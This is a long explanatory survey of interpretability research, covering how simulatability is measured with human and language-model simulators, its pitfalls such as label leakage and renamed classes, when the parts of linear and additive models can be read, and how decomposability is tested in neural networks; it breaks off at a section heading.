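Suppose a model bases its loan decisions on the applicant's debt ratio and postcode but mentions only the debt ratio in its explanations. A simulator that relies on these explanations will predict the model's decisions correctly when only the debt ratio changes and, let's assume, always incorrectly when the postcode changes. If 90 of 100 altered applications change only the debt ratio and 10 change the postcode, the simulator scores 90%. With 50 of each, it scores 50%, even though the model and its explanations are the same.

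Something similar probably explains much of the disagreement among the 2026 studies. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the positive one because they studied unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations rather than classification of structured records. When a model classifies patients, the conventional reasons are often the right ones, which fits the finding that another model's explanation helps almost as much as the model's own. Conventional reasons tend to fail for behaviour that was selected because someone flagged it as unexpected. Hase and Potts also selected for surprise by keeping only questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed, and they too found that untrained reasoning added very little.

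The strength of the simulators can't account for the whole difference. Stronger simulators gained less from explanations of patient records, but in the study of unexpected behaviour even the weakest simulator gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations.

Mayne and colleagues provide better evidence in an additional experiment. They kept the same five simulators but replaced the records with written questions about social stereotypes, and used a language model to generate the altered versions. Normalised gain fell from 36% to 9% for Qwen3-32B and from 35% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B. In another experiment, they let the altered records differ from the originals in more features, and normalised gain fell as the differences grew.

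So a gain is specific to both the explanation and the set of altered inputs used. Chen and colleagues recommend that users and developers decide which inputs matter to them. A hospital could use its own patients' records to check whether explanations are reliable in ordinary cases. An auditor looking for hidden influences would have to change details of the input that the explanations leave out.

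## Can a language model replace the person in a simulatability test?

A language model can take the person's place in a simulatability test, but nobody has shown that its score measures how much explanations would help people. In the few direct comparisons, language models and people often disagree about which explanations help. A language model can also score well without using the explanations, according to a September 2026 replication of the best-known automated test.

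Researchers automate the test mainly because human participants are expensive. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) needed 1,800 human responses to check less than 1% of their data in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. For *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) spent about $7 asking GPT-4o mini for almost half a million predictions, 20 in each of about 24,000 prompts. Colin and colleagues collected about 15,000 predictions from 723 people in their image experiments.

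The basic score is still the gain in accuracy from adding explanations.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

This score can be high for the trivial reason that the explanation states the model's answer. In one of Hase and colleagues' examples, a model has to choose whether John found his old water hose in a garden shed, a hardware store or a garage. Its explanation is "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses", so a reader can name the model's answer without seeing the question.

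Hase and colleagues call this label leakage. An explanation leaks if the simulator can predict the model's output from the explanation alone. Explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time for common-sense questions like the one about the hose, and about 97% of the time in a task about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion, but they want a score that doesn't mostly reward it.

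Their simulator was T5, a small language model that they trained to predict outputs from the input, the explanation or both. For each example $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 if adding the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score averages $d_i$ separately over the $n_1$ explanations that leak and the $n_0$ that don't, then gives the two averages equal weight:

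$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \text{ leaks}} d_i + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i \text{ does not leak}} d_i\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. These raise the simulator's accuracy on their examples from 60% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it on theirs from 50% to 40%. The basic score is the overall gain of 35 points, but the adjusted score averages the two groups equally, which gives (40 − 10)/2 = 15 points.

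The adjustment changed the ranking on the common-sense questions:

| Source of the explanations | Simulator's accuracy with explanations | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model that writes a reason for each option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Model that answers, then explains its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model that explains without seeing its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

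The model that explained its answer afterwards was the easiest to predict, but its explanations had no measurable benefit after the adjustment (the margins of error are about 4 points). Crowdworkers who rated the explanations also tended to prefer ones that leaked the answer, and their ratings did not correlate well with the adjusted score.

The correction for leakage is only partial. When an explanation leaks, a simulator that reads it will nearly always be right, so the gain in that group mostly depends on how often the simulator would have been wrong without it, and therefore on how hard the questions are. The other half of the score comes from examples whose explanations don't leak, and there can be very few of these. At a leak rate of 97%, there are 3 in every 100.

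### ConSim and renamed classes

Poché and colleagues avoided this kind of leakage the same way the better experiments with people did, by not showing explanations of the test inputs. They tested explanations based on concepts, which are recurring patterns in a classifier's internal activity. In most of their prompts, each concept appears as a short list of the words that activate it most.

The simulator first receives a description of the task, often with the concepts that matter most for each class. In most versions it also gets 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, and sometimes the concepts behind each prediction. It then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. The researchers chose the 40 texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

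GPT-4o mini can already tell a surgeon's biography from a photographer's. When the prompts used the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that the simulator was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts, so they also ran a version with uninformative names, in which "Surgeon" became "Class_0". The simulator then also had to work out which label stood for surgeons, and explanations clearly raised accuracy.

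Across all settings, three of the five concept-finding methods ranked above having no explanation and two below it. With two Gemini models, the same method ranked first and the same two methods were among the bottom three. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

### The September 2026 replication

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which shares two authors with ConSim, repeats and extends these experiments. It uses six text datasets: biographies labelled by occupation, news articles, two sets of movie reviews and two of short texts labelled by emotion. Two of the datasets have 28 classes each, so the researchers used groups of three classes, favouring those the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. They explained one existing classifier per dataset and drew 50 sets of 40 texts for each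 dataset or group, again with the classifier wrong on half of the texts.

The simulators were Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Phi-4, in versions with at most 15 billion parameters. The researchers compared each prompt that had explanations with a matching one that had none:

| Explanations in the prompt | Examples of the classifier's predictions? | Baseline without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts for each class | No | Task description only |
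| Concepts for each class | Yes | Task description and examples |
| Concepts for each class and each example | Yes | Task description and examples |
| Attribution scores for the words in each example | Yes | Task description and examples |
| Written reasons for each example's prediction | Yes | Task description and examples |

The original ranking of concept methods largely held up, but with real class names, the explanations again added little. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 averaged about 64% to 68% with every prompt. Concepts generally added one to three points. Attribution scores produced a significant gain only for Qwen, and written reasons produced no significant gain for any of the three. The last result is unsurprising because a separate language model wrote the reasons and had no special access to how the classifier worked.

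Llama did worse with all five kinds of explanation, significantly so for four. The researchers note that it was the weakest simulator and that the results agree much better without it. Its weakness may explain the difference, but dropping simulators after seeing their results can make almost any set look consistent.

### How a simulator can score 70% without explanations

If the texts are balanced so that the classifier is right on half of them, as in the experiments with people, a simulator that always gives the true label scores 50%. To score 70%, a simulator that predicts all of the classifier's correct answers must also predict at least 40% of its wrong answers. A simulator that predicts only 90% of the correct answers must predict at least half of the wrong ones.

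On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when given only the task description and class names. The prompt included none of the classifier's predictions and no explanations, so they can't have learned its behavior from the prompt. Many of the classifier's "errors" are probably on texts where any competent reader would disagree with the dataset's label. If a biography labelled "physician" is mostly about operations, both the classifier and the simulator may label its subject a surgeon. This counts as a correct simulation, even though the simulator has no information about this particular classifier.

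The replication's shortcut hypothesis is that simulators rely mainly on what they already know about the task, while explanations change their predictions only slightly. Several results fit it:

- On average, any two prompts led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts, even when one of them contained neither examples nor explanations.
- On one of the movie-review datasets, all four simulators gave the true label over 90% of the time when they had no examples, with or without concepts. Across all prompts, they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of texts, about what someone would score by always giving the true label.
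- For the dentist, physician and surgeon group, one method's main concept for dentists was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and similar terms. Another method's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which it listed as evidence *against* the class. Qwen's average score was 0.712 with either method.
- Explanations helped most with groups of similar emotions, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, where simulators did worse without them.

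Telling the simulator outright to reproduce another classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

None of this shows that simulators ignore explanations. The explanations may have contained little information that the simulators didn't already have, and the researchers say they can't rule this out. For example, "teeth" is a sensible concept for dentists, but it doesn't indicate which dentists the classifier mistakes for surgeons. A better test would use a classifier with a planted rule, such as labelling everyone who attended a certain university a physician, and an explanation that states the rule. A simulator that still labelled those people by their actual jobs would be ignoring useful information.

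### An explanation that only translates the labels

Renaming the classes was meant to stop the simulator from classifying the texts itself. To test this, the researchers added a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class. With real names, the explanation for a prediction of "surgeon" is the concept "surgeon", which adds nothing. With renamed classes, the same explanation links Class_0 to "surgeon", so the simulator can translate the labels and go back to classifying the texts itself.

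This baseline contains no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method when the classes were renamed. For Qwen, the average score with this baseline was 13.8 points higher than with no explanation and 2.2 points higher than with the best real method, a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to describe the classifier's activity using a few patterns at a time). The sparse autoencoder thus gained about 11.6 points over no explanation. It gained about 2 points at most when the classes had their real names and there was nothing to translate. So most of its apparent benefit with renamed classes probably came from words that revealed what the labels meant.

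The 2020 leakage adjustment would not detect this, because it checks whether each explanation reveals the answer to its own example. Here a handful of explanations reveal the code for all the answers. Masking class names in the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since "scalpel" and "operating theatre" identify the surgeons just as well.

The researchers conclude that automated scores can be misleading, whether or not the classes are renamed, but not that the explanations were worthless or that every language model would behave the same way. Their simulators were fairly small, ran without step-by-step reasoning, and had almost certainly been trained on such tasks. A larger model might make better use of explanations, but it would also need them less to classify the texts.

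They recommend including more of the classifier's errors and a baseline that leaks only the labels, such as classes-as-concepts. They also recommend using new or difficult tasks, several simulators with separate results for each, and enough random samples for stable estimates. They want papers to report the size of a gain along with its significance. Including more errors would make it harder to score well with true labels alone, but a simulator would still get credit for making the same mistakes as the classifier, so the prompt without explanations remains essential.

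### Do automated scores track human ones?

The most detailed check is still the one from 2020, in which three of the researchers took over T5's role for 600 examples, with each seeing the input, the explanation or both. Their results matched T5's on whether the explanation leaked in 78% of the examples, but matched less often on whether it helped. The explanation helped T5 in 159 cases, but helped the human simulators in only 50 of these. In another 104, it made no difference to them, often because they could already predict the answer from the question. The rank correlation between human and automated scores for individual examples was 0.29.

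The comparison isn't entirely fair to the people, because T5 had trained on the answers it was predicting and the people had no practice. Hase and colleagues also found that people were better at predicting answers given by people, and T5 was better at predicting answers given by a model. If this holds generally, automated tests will make models look more predictable than people find them.

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) replaced the participants in an existing study with seven language models. The participants had predicted the output of an app that decided whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe. They had also judged whether explanations were helpful and rated their own confidence. The two best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions, and one of them, Qwen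 2 72B, reproduced all of the conclusions about prediction. All seven models did worst on confidence.

Poché and colleagues cite this work as showing high correlations with human performance, but six matches out of nine don't support a claim that strong. If each match were a coin flip, a model would get at least six about a quarter of the time, and at least one of seven independent models would do so nearly nine times in ten. The real chance rate is unknown, but one study with nine conclusions is too little evidence to settle whether a model can replace people in these tests. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also note that the models may have seen the original study in training.

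Hong and Roth's January 2026 experiment is less encouraging. Explanations helped two model simulators far more than they helped people. People's predictions matched a simulator's 60% of the time without explanations and 59% of the time when both saw the same explanation. Which altered questions were most useful for testing explanations also depended on the simulator. Replacing key terms worked best for the weaker one, while changing quantity words was among the best choices for the stronger one.

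Different simulators sometimes agree. In their June study, Hong and Roth repeated part of the test with DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5 mini. Step-by-step reasoning again helped most (a gain of 17.9 points, compared with 24.0 for GPT-5 mini), and reworded evidence again helped very little. But in 2020, switching the simulator from T5 to RoBERTa changed the adjusted score for human explanations of sentence pairs from 4.3 to −1.1, which is within its margin of error of zero.

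Agreement among simulators helps check that a ranking doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but it is weak evidence about people because simulators can share the same shortcut. In the replication, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 made the same prediction about 85% of the time, and on the movie reviews they agreed largely because they were all giving the true label.

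## When do the parts of a linear or additive model have clear meanings?

The parts of a linear or additive model have clear meanings only if the reader also knows how the inputs were recorded, which other features the model contains and, when features interact, how their joint effect was divided. Even a small model whose features all have ordinary names can fail to be decomposable because of its inputs, parameters or calculations.

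### Inputs with misleading names

The pneumonia model from earlier sections comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The dataset lists a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, which means that staff either didn't measure the rate or assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model's heart-rate curve describes no patients in that range. The researchers discovered this only because the curve looked odd.

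Results of the blood urea nitrogen test, which can reveal kidney damage, are coded the same way. The model predicts a lower risk of death at 0, probably because doctors didn't order the test for patients who seemed healthy. Someone who took the 0 literally would draw a conclusion about blood chemistry from a pattern in doctors' decisions.

Other inputs are readable only to specialists. In the same paper, a model of hospital readmission has 3,956 features, including how much mesna, a drug given with chemotherapy, a patient received. Developers can also consider readability when they choose features. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) selects features for how understandable they are as well as how informative they are.

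### A weight that changes sign

Weights can be harder to interpret than inputs. Lipton gives the example of flu and vaccination, whose association can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. The following invented numbers for 2,000 people show how this can happen:

| Group | People | Flu cases | Flu rate |
|---|---|---|---|
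| Older, vaccinated | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Older, unvaccinated | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Younger, vaccinated | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Younger, unvaccinated | 800 | 80 | 10% |

Overall, 21% of vaccinated people caught flu, compared with 14% of unvaccinated people. A linear model with vaccination as its only feature therefore gives it a positive weight:

$$\text{flu risk} = 0.14 + 0.07 \cdot \text{vaccinated}$$

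Adding age makes the weight negative:

$$\text{flu risk} = 0.10 - 0.05 \cdot \text{vaccinated} + 0.20 \cdot \text{older}$$

In the smaller model, which omits age, the weight on vaccination also reflects the effect of age. Older people make up 80% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated, a difference of 0.6, and being older adds 0.20 to the risk. The weight on vaccination is therefore −0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.07.

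Each weight correctly describes its model. The positive weight comes from comparing all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people, and the negative weight comes from comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same age group. So "the effect of vaccination with the other features fixed" has no definite meaning until someone lists the other features. Adding immunodeficiency might change the weight again, and none of these weights has to equal the causal effect of the vaccine.

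In the extreme case, two features are exact copies of each other, and the data determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 3 and 0 then give the same predictions as weights of 10 and −7.

### Shape functions and the asthma effect

Additive models replace each weight with a curve, the shape function. The pneumonia model also has terms for pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

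Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, $g$ converts it into a logit, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The model has 46 terms for single features and ten for pairs of features, and people can view the pair terms as heat maps. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means a higher risk than average.

The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 until 50, reaches zero at around 70 and rises to 0.35 at 86. If the other terms are all zero and the baseline risk is 10%, the risk is about 8% for a 40-year-old and 14% for an 86-year-old. A linear model would add the same amount to the logit for each year of age.

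The curve also jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, but they can't rule out overfitting or the influence of other features. They also note that adding or removing a correlated feature and retraining the model would change the curves, just as it changed the flu weight. So a curve can describe the model exactly without making clear what is true of patients.

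Even so, readable terms exposed a dangerous pattern. In the 1990s, researchers found that neural networks predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than logistic regression. But a separate rule-based system had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers concluded that the networks must have learned this too. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they didn't know what else might need correcting.

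The same asthma effect was visible in the additive model. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps because such patients get earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the old rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those effects.

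This readability didn't reduce accuracy. The additive model with pairs ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for a random forest, an opaque combination of many trees.

Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the model by setting the asthma term to zero or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. This is safer than deleting the feature and retraining, because the retrained model could reproduce part of the misleading effect through other features that are common among people with asthma, such as wheezing.

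Whether the term needs repair depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) calls the original model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know which patients are likely to die given the care they usually receive, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

### When adding up the parts is hard to interpret

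An additive model only sums its terms, but the sum is a logit. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least one point to it. One point raises a risk of 10% to about 23%, and a risk of 50% to about 73%. A reader who knows only the temperature term therefore can't tell how many percentage points a fever adds to the risk.

Terms for pairs of features cause a more serious problem. Among patients without cancer, the pneumonia model's predicted risk rises with age, but the term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest patients with cancer. To learn the effect of age, a reader has to combine the age curve with every heat map that includes age. An effect can also be divided between the curves and the heat maps in more than one way.

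Suppose a lender's model adds 1 to an applicant's logit if the applicant has both a late payment ($x_1 = 1$) and high debt ($x_2 = 1$), and adds nothing otherwise. The added amount is $x_1 x_2$, which equals

$$0.25 + 0.5(x_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 - 0.5) + (x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5)$$

Main effects are the terms that depend on one feature, and the interaction is the term that depends on both. The table shows three ways to write the same model:

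| Version | Constant | Main effect of each feature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination counts | 0 | None | Adds 1 if both are present |
| Each counts, minus an overlap | 0 | Adds 1 | Subtracts 1 if at least one is present |
| The expression above | 0.25 | Raises the logit by 0.5 | Adds 0.25 if the features match, subtracts 0.25 if they differ |

All three make the same predictions for every applicant. But an auditor who looked only at the main effects would conclude that a late payment has no effect, adds 1 or adds 0.5, depending on which one they examined.

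### Purification depends on the population

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes choosing among such versions by counting as interaction only what the main effects can't explain. Each row and column of an interaction table must then average zero, weighted by how common each combination of features is. Statisticians call the result a functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition.

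Their algorithm, called purification, moves averages out of the interaction. Take the version in which only the combination counts, and suppose that all four combinations of late payments and debt are equally common:

1. Among applicants with a late payment, the interaction is 0 without high debt and 1 with it. The average, 0.5, moves to the main effect of late payments, leaving −0.5 and 0.5.
2. The interaction now averages −0.25 for applicants without high debt and 0.25 for those with it. These averages move to the main effect of debt.
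3. The main effect of late payments is now 0 or 0.5. Its average, 0.25, moves to the constant.

The last row of the table shows the result. The predictions never change, because the algorithm adds to one part whatever it takes from another. It reaches the same result from either of the other versions. The result is unique unless the features are related in a degenerate way, such as when late payments and high debt always occur together.

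However, the weights come from a population, and a different population gives different main effects. If a share $p$ of applicants have a late payment, a share $q$ have high debt and the two are independent, the purified version is

$$x_1 x_2 = pq + q(x_1 - p) + p(x_2 - q) + (x_1 - p)(x_2 - q)$$

The main effect of a late payment is now $q$, which is 0.1 in a town where 10% of applicants have high debt and 0.9 in a town where 90% do. The lender could use the same model in both towns and give every applicant the same prediction as before, but the effect it reports for late payments would be nine times as large in the second town, because a purified main effect depends on the population as well as the model.

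Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to imitate COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that the strength of the purified main effects varied considerably with the assumed population. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified term for latitude and longitude suggested that the most expensive homes were in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error.

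The training method also affects how much there is to purify. The type of model that Caruana and colleagues used leaves less, because it fits the single-feature curves before the pairs. In one such model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve but clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appeared in many pairs.

Lengerich and colleagues regard the true distribution of the data as the correct one, but acknowledge that people seldom know it. Purification doesn't always make a model easier to read. "Adds 1 if both are present" is a much simpler description of the lender's rule than the purified version, although it is only one of many possible descriptions. Whether features interact at all also depends on the scale of the output. For example, $x_1 x_2$ contains an interaction, but its logarithm is the sum $\log x_1 + \log x_2$.

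### One curve per condition

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* avoids heat maps by giving a feature several curves and using simple conditions to choose between them. In its model of hourly bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

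On this dataset, the typical prediction error was about 100 rentals for an ordinary additive model, 62 with conditional curves and 55 with pairwise terms. Conditional curves therefore gave most of the reduction in error that pairwise terms did. But across all 14 datasets with numerical outputs, a standard model with pairwise terms was more accurate on eight and less accurate on one.

Temperature has separate curves for night and day, so moving from 6 am to 7 am changes the contribution of temperature as well as that of the hour. A dotted line on the hour's plot marks this, and the extra change can range from 36 to 334 rentals.

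Each feature now has a single contribution to each prediction, but how the prediction is divided between features is still partly a choice. The lender's rule could become two curves for late payments, one for each level of debt, or two curves for debt, one for each level of late payments. An applicant with both problems would get the same prediction either way, but the interaction would count toward a different feature. The training algorithm keeps whichever set of curves better reproduces a more complex model. Retraining on five overlapping subsets of the data produced the same full set of conditions in all five models for 71% of features.

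People can also use an attribution method to divide each pair's contribution between its features. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested such methods on models whose terms they could read directly. For features that interacted, the researchers compared the combined scores, so they did not test how a method split the interaction. For an additive model of credit risk, LIME's scores were almost unrelated to the real contributions. The scores from SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, were very close to the real contributions. All the methods became less accurate as the researchers added interactions.

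### Measuring both criteria with formulas

Few studies test whether people can understand the parts of a model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* reports a survey that used 1,000 randomly generated formulas, with separate questions for simulatability and decomposability. Each of the 334 respondents answered four questions of each kind, giving 2,672 answers in total, and rated their confidence in each answer.

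For simulatability, people estimated a formula's output or picked its graph. In one question, they estimated the value of $(5x_1+1)/\cos(x_2-3.14)$ when $x_1$ is 8 and $x_2$ is 6.28. The answer is about −41. For decomposability, people judged how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether $5\sin^{0.5}(x-3.14)$ is bounded and always defined for $x$ between −1 and 1. It is bounded, but it is undefined for positive $x$ because that requires the square root of a negative number.

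The researchers then combined the answers to both kinds of question, multiplied the share of correct answers by average confidence, and fitted a linear model to the result:

$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\ell - 0.5n_o - 3.4n_{nao} - 4.5n_{naoc}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of symbols in the formula, $n_o$ is the number of operations, $n_{nao}$ is the number of operations, such as sines, that are not basic arithmetic, and $n_{naoc}$ is the number of times one such non-arithmetic operation sits directly inside another. Adding another variable with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points, and putting an existing cosine inside a sine lowers it by 8.6. In data from 73 groups of similar formulas, the model explained about half of the variation in scores.

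The researchers pooled the answers into one score, so it can't show whether people find some formulas easy to simulate but hard to decompose. The decomposability questions also differ from Lipton's criterion because they are about how the whole formula behaves as one variable changes. The variables have no real-world meaning either, so none of the formulas would meet his requirement for readable inputs.

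### How well people read additive models

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used bike rental data to test people on plots with meaningful features. In the study of conditional curves, 25 participants answered two questions about the effect of the hour with each of two kinds of plot. They got 54% right with conditional curves and 34% with the curve and heat maps of a model that includes pairs of features. Most of the difference came from a question about how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals, which 40% answered correctly with conditional curves and 12% with heat maps. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert did no better than the others with heat maps. Participants saw the two kinds of plot in a fixed order, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

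In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained an additive model on too little data, so that some of its curves were implausible. One curve predicted more rentals in high winds. Forty-two participants studied the plots and 16 example predictions, with help from either a chatbot or written guidance. They then answered questions about how the model behaved and where it went wrong.

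| Question | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave? | 48% | 20% |
| Where does it make large errors? | 33% | 17% |

If people guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to only about 35% of the questions about behaviour and 20% of those about errors. The chatbot made no significant difference. Yet participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. Kruschel and colleagues can't tell whether people predicted better than the model because they understood it or because they used common sense about cycling, and the study had no group without plots.

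In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 additive models that were about equally accurate but had different plots. Some left out a feature, some included more feature pairs, and some had curves that were smoother or could only rise or only fall. Unlike the three versions of the lender's rule, these are different models, so someone has to choose one before interpreting its parts, and accuracy gives little reason to prefer one set of curves to another.

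The researchers gave 53 people a model chosen to match their ratings of earlier models, and gave 55 others a random model. The matching produced 44 different models. The researchers take this as evidence that people have distinct needs, but on its own it is weak evidence, because 53 random draws from 92 models would produce about 40 different ones.

Participants then wrote down five insights for a bike-rental manager. Insights averaged 1.82 out of 6 with a matched model and 1.88 with a random one. Both groups rated the models very useful, although Rosenberger and colleagues found that most insights only described the plots.

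## How is decomposability tested in neural networks?

To test decomposability in a neural network, researchers propose a set of parts, then check whether someone can describe each part, whether the parts together reproduce the network, and whether changing a part has the effect expected from its description. Nobody has yet found parts that pass all three tests for a whole language model. The best results come from very small models or narrow tasks in larger ones.

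### Why single neurons often fail

The obvious parts of a network are its neurons, which each compute one weighted sum. A neuron meets Lipton's definition only if there is an intuitive explanation of what it does, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) studied a small network with 100 unrelated inputs but only 50 neurons. Its task is to double each positive input and leave the others unchanged. If each neuron handled one input, half of the inputs would have no neuron. The trained network instead spreads the work for each input over several neurons, so each neuron works on several inputs. This does little harm because few inputs are active at once. However, it means that no single neuron has a short description, even though the network's task can be described in one sentence.

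Many researchers suspect that language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, a phenomenon called superposition. If so, the meaningful parts may be patterns of activity across multiple neurons.

### Three tests that can disagree

Call the three checks the description test, the reconstruction test and the editing test. An invented network with two neurons shows how they can disagree. It predicts whether a borrower will default from two yes-or-no features, late payments ($L$) and high debt ($D$), which are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

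$$h_1 = L + D \qquad h_2 = D - L \qquad z = 1.5h_1 + 0.5h_2$$

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives a logit of $z = L + 2D$, so late payments add 1 and high debt adds 2. The neuron $h_1$ has the same value for someone who only pays late as for someone who only has high debt.

| Proposed parts | Clear descriptions? | Reproduce the network? | Edits work as described? |
|---|---|---|---|
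| The two neurons | No | Yes | No description to test |
| High debt alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| One part for each of the four kinds of applicant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Late payments and high debt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row is a lookup table. One of its parts is "late payments and high debt: logit 3", which is clear, and the four parts together give every applicant the right logit. But in this network, the logit for applicants with both problems is always the sum of the logits for each one, so no change to the weights can alter it and leave everyone else's alone. The table makes such a change look possible.

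The parts in the last row are patterns across both neurons. Late payments raise $h_1$ by 1 and lower $h_2$ by 1. Removing that pattern lowers the logit by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, as its description predicts.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar lookup table with one part for every training example. The table reproduces the network's outputs perfectly on those examples, and anyone could build it without looking inside the network.

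### Scoring descriptions automatically

A language model has far too many parts for people to describe by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the description test, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 reads some text along with the neuron's activation (how strongly it responds) at each word, and writes a short description.
2. A simulator, again GPT-4, reads the description and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation at each word.
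3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Forward simulation can be applied to part of a model. A simulator uses a description of the part as the explanation and predicts the part's activation. A good score shows that the description is useful to that simulator, but it does not show that the part has only one meaning.

Suppose a neuron's activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, where the 8 is for "Texas" and the 6 is for an unrelated word, "gearbox". A simulator given only the description "responds to places in Texas" might predict 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about 0.75, although the description omits half of what the neuron responds to.

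Later methods change the predictor and the prediction task. Choi and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, then kept the one that best helped a specially trained simulator predict the neuron's activations. In intruder detection, a language model is given several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. This tests whether the activating texts have something in common without requiring a description, so a part can pass before anyone has worked out what the texts share.

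Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test descriptions of single weights without a simulator. A language model describes where a weight matters by writing a short program that returns yes or no for each position in a text. The program passes if keeping the weight only at the yes positions undoes at least 75% of the damage from deleting it everywhere, and keeping it only at the no positions undoes at most 25%. It also can't return yes at more than half of all positions, since otherwise a program that always returned yes would pass.

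For one weight in a model of Python code, the program outputs "yes" at the words "import" and "from", and it accounts for all of the damage. This method measures a part's effect on the output, whereas the 2023 method measures activation, and a part can be active without affecting the output. But the program shows only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

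The candidate parts here are features, the patterns that a sparse autoencoder learns. At each word, a few features add up to roughly the network's activity. In the two-neuron example, the features might be the patterns for late payments and high debt.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features. They generated artificial data from known features. Three of four leading types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right features.

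In real networks nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which either the features' directions or their patterns of activation were constrained to random values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

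Trained features may still be meaningful despite these results, since the partly random versions still learned something. But an interpretability score of 0.90 is much less impressive when random directions or activations score nearly as well. The classes-as-concepts baseline in the previous section revealed the same kind of problem.

Another difficulty is that the number of features depends on how many the researcher allows. In their 2026 study, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation. Whether the limit was about 4,000 or 32,000 features, the transcoders used nearly all of them, mostly by splitting broad features into narrower ones. This makes it hard to say that a network has a particular set of parts, since doubling the limit roughly doubles their number.

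### Components of the parameters

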